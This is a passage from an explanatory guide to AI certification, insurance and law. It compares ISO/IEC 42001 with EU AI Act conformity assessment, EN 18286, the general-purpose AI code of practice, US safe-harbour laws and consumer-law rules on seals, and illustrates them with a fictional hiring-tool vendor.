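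An insurer would also need claims data to offer certified companies a discount. If 2% of uncertified companies and 1% of certified ones made a claim each year, the insurer would need a year of data on about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 350 certified organisations, it would have to insure all of them for nearly seven years, and their AI systems would have changed many times by then.

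Unlike a researcher, an insurer doesn't need to know whether certification made companies safer or whether safer companies were more likely to apply, as long as certified companies make fewer claims. They might no longer do so once insurers offer a discount for certification, because careless companies would then have a reason to get certified too.

Shared technology is a harder problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it can expect about ten a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. But if all 1,000 companies build on the same language model, and the claims come from a fault in it that occurs once a century on average, the insurer will have no claims in most years and 1,000 in a bad one. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves. Certifying each company separately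 doesn't reduce this risk, though a certificate that names the suppliers of the underlying models, as Automation Anywhere's does, at least helps the insurer see it.

An insurer can also ask for information that the public rarely gets, such as failure rates, incident reports and notice of model changes, and can make cover depend on it. The supermarket chain could therefore ask Brackenfold for its insurance policy as well as its certificate. An insurer that has agreed to pay up to £10 million for discriminatory rankings has a strong interest in how the tool treats women. If the policy excludes discrimination claims, the chain learns that the insurer was unwilling to take that risk, at least for the premium Brackenfold paid.

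## What voluntary instruments count for in law

The law usually gives a voluntary certificate no special status, though buyers and insurers can decide for themselves how much it is worth. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how an organisation manages AI, does not replace that assessment.

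The law lists employment as a high-risk area, so the duty would apply to Brackenfold if it sold its CV-ranking tool in the EU.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Conformity assessment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Who decides what is good enough? | Largely the company | The law, and in a dispute the authorities and courts |
| What does it cover? | Management of AI, within a scope the company chooses | A particular system and its provider's quality management |
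| Who carries it out? | A certification body | The provider or an outside assessor, depending on the system |
| What happens without it? | Some customers may go elsewhere | The provider may not sell the system in the EU |

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, whom Brackenfold pays, could accept Brackenfold's own limit for the gap between qualified men and women. The law sets no maximum gap either, but Brackenfold would have to justify its limit to the authority enforcing the AI Act, which doesn't have to accept it.

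These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The main reasons were that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities.

A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Brackenfold could therefore avoid the assessment at first by launching its tool in November 2027, though weekly updates might soon end the exemption. If public authorities are meant to use a system, its provider must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

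### Who assesses a high-risk system

Many high-risk systems never need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has appointed for this work. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rules, which the 2026 regulation has since amended for products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied officially recognised standards; otherwise a notified body |
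| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Depends on the safety law for that product; often a notified body |

Brackenfold would assess its own tool, which is a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's vocabulary. The European Union's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management meets the law, examines the technical documentation to see whether the system also meets the law, and confirms that the documentation matches how it developed the system and monitors it in use.

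Companies that sell assessments don't always make this clear. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a webinar by the British certifier BSI, states on one slide that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI in the EU will need a third-party assessment. This is wrong for most of the listed uses.

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) criticise the reliance on self-assessment. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a professional interest in outside assessment, but they point to a real weakness. A provider that assesses itself has to do so only once, and no outsider later checks its quality management. The voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is stricter in this respect, because an auditor comes back every year.

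The law adds other safeguards to self-assessment. The provider must monitor the system after selling it, and authorities can investigate and impose fines. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning, changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses if self-assessment proves too weak.

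For products, the 2026 regulation fixed one problem that Jacobs and colleagues had found. Under the original law, a notified body could sometimes examine an AI product without examining its maker's quality management. The Commission's first proposal would have added that check but dropped the rules on examining the system itself, whereas the final text requires both.

AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own safety law requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices don't need one, so the high-risk rules don't cover the AI in them, even where Jacobs and colleagues think a wrong answer could kill a patient.

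BSI, an outside assessor, obtained temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body in March to assess biometric systems under the AI Act (BSI, 2026).

### Presumption of conformity

The AI Act describes many of its requirements in general terms. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, set out more detailed steps for meeting those requirements. A company that follows such a standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

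If an authority questions Brackenfold's quality management and the company designed its own procedures, it has to explain why they satisfy the law. If it followed a harmonised standard instead, it can show that it did so, and the authority then has to find what is wrong. The authority could still succeed, for example by showing that Brackenfold had a complaints procedure but did not read the complaints.

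A published standard creates this presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it, found it satisfactory and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman. In the same reply, the Commission states that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant", which is a little too strong because a presumption can be overturned.

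EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the AI Act, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for it. It covers the quality-management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI. The standard came out in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October. The presumption of conformity depends on that citation, but BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) was already advertising the presumption on 23 July.

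EN 18286 concerns quality management, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or that its training data are suitable. Other standards are meant to cover those subjects, but Naderi and colleagues still listed them as drafts in July. The gap matters most for biometrics, because a provider can't choose self-assessment until recognised standards cover the requirements for the system itself.

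A company also gains the presumption by following the standard, whether or not it holds a certificate. Brackenfold could apply EN 18286 without hiring an auditor. A certificate would be useful evidence that it had followed the standard, but an authority could still look at the company's records and disagree.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute

Naderi and colleagues, whose employer sells services for both standards, find that they overlap most in general management tasks and least in the rules for individual products. Three differences show why one can't stand in for the other:

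| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Requirements for the process, with controls the company selects | Verification and validation of each AI system |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of how well the organisation's management works | Monitoring of the systems in use, as Article 72 of the AI Act requires |
| Serious incidents | No equivalent of the legal reporting duty | A procedure for reporting them to the authorities |

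If Brackenfold discovers that its tool has been unlawfully rejecting women, ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to correct the problem and look for the cause, but it can largely keep the matter private. Under the AI Act, it would probably have to report the problem, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. EN 18286 requires a procedure for reporting such incidents.

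The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines "quality" as compliance with regulation, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets a certified company set many of its own objectives. Under the draft, a provider can choose how to meet a legal requirement, including with a method it developed itself, but it cannot omit the requirement even if its own risk assessment finds it unnecessary.

The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final law, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A company that already holds the certificate has still done part of the work, and mainly needs to add the legal duties and the evidence for each system.

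An EN 18286 certificate could mislead buyers if the company's AI is not high-risk. Such a company may still want to use the standard, but Naderi and colleagues estimate that only about 47% of its clauses would then be fully assessable. Another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% would have little content because they depend on legal duties the company doesn't have. The researchers warn that, without clear declarations about this, certified "quality" would mean almost nothing. A buyer who sees an EN 18286 certificate should therefore ask whether the product is high-risk and which clauses the auditor applied.

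### What signing the EU code changes

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. The 2026 regulation states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. But providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance because the Commission found it adequate in August 2025.

If a company that has signed the code breaks the AI Act, the AI Office can still fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the fine, the AI Office must take the company's commitments under the code into account. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself. If a signatory missed one of the code's deadlines, the AI Office would have good reason to start asking questions, but it would still have to show that the company had also broken the law.

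Some voluntary commitments can become legally binding. The 2026 regulation put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If the office investigates one of these systems, the provider can offer commitments to fix any problems, and the office can make them binding through a decision it must publish. A provider that then breaks these commitments faces fines and possibly daily penalties. By contrast, no authority can enforce the White House or Seoul commitments.

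### Legal protection in exchange for verification

In the United States, some laws reward companies for following a recognised framework. Under an Ohio cybersecurity law in force since 2018, a business that reasonably conforms to a framework such as the ISO 27000 series has a defence against claims that poor security led to a data breach.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, similarly protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a risk framework from the standards institute NIST or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly count as one. Neither law requires independent verification, though a certificate might help a company prove its case.

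As proposed in 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not pass that year.

The case for such a law is that it gives companies a reason to invite outside checks even when customers don't ask for them. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, instead of learning years later what a jury considered reasonable. Private verifiers could also update their requirements faster than a legislature.

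The main objection is that injured people may lose compensation because a verifier made a mistake. Legal protection can also weaken a company's reasons to be careful. Suppose lawsuits over biased rankings cost Brackenfold $200,000 a year on average, and better testing would reduce this to $40,000. The testing costs $120,000 a year, so the company gains $40,000 by doing it. Now suppose certification halves what the company pays in lawsuits:

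| Invented yearly costs | Without better testing | With better testing |
|---|---|---|
| No legal protection | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| Certified, with legal protection | $100,000 | $140,000 |

Once certified, Brackenfold would save money by dropping the better testing. The law would then make the tool worse, unless the verifier insisted on that testing and so kept the public as safe as before. The argument for legal protection therefore depends heavily on the verifiers, who would usually have to compete for business from the companies they certify. The random assignment and repeat checks that made auditors in Gujarat more honest would help with verifiers too.

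If the law gave certified companies full immunity, victims would have no claim against them. A rebuttable presumption that the company took reasonable care would let a victim win by showing that it did not, for instance because it hid test results from the verifier. This is fairer to victims, but it gives companies less certainty, and victims would need access to the company's records to rebut the presumption.

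### When a seal breaks the law

A voluntary mark can create legal duties for the company that displays it, because consumer law covers what companies tell their customers. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices completely bans traders from displaying a quality mark without authorisation, falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct, or falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product.

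The directive can also apply to a company that actually signed a code. Breaking the code can count as misleading if the company advertised that it was bound by it, the promise was firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect what consumers buy. "We will publish test results within 30 days" could meet these conditions but "we aspire to fairness" could not, so vague promises are legally safer for companies.

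Since 27 September 2026, EU law has also banned labels about a product's environmental or social characteristics unless a public authority established them or they rest on a proper certification scheme, in which someone independent of both the scheme owner and the trader monitors compliance. It is unclear whether a seal for fair or ethical AI counts as a label about social characteristics, but the directive's examples of such characteristics include equal treatment and human rights. If it does, a scheme owner that carries out all the assessments itself would have to change its scheme before companies could show the seal to consumers.

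In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, as it did when the seal provider TRUSTe skipped its annual reviews. It has also acted against a company's own claims about its AI. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had advertised its facial-recognition software as free of gender and racial bias without the evidence to support this. The company had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said these came from about 100,000 people. The settlement bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing.

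An objective claim without a reasonable basis can itself be deceptive, so the FTC did not need to prove that the software was biased. The same reasoning could apply to a seal. If Brackenfold displayed a "Fair AI" badge that it got by filling in a form, it would need better evidence than the form to support the claim that its AI is fair.

A company can also mislead customers about a genuine certificate, for example by describing its ISO/IEC 42001 certification as proof that it treats every applicant fairly. If the wording is less clear, a court has to decide how customers would understand it.

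Consumer law helps the supermarket chain less, because the chain is buying as a business. It may have a claim under the rules on misrepresentation or misleading advertising to businesses, but its contract is a better place to start. The contract could require Brackenfold to keep its certificate valid, report any suspension within a few days and keep the gap between qualified men and women below an agreed limit, so that Brackenfold owes the chain a particular result.
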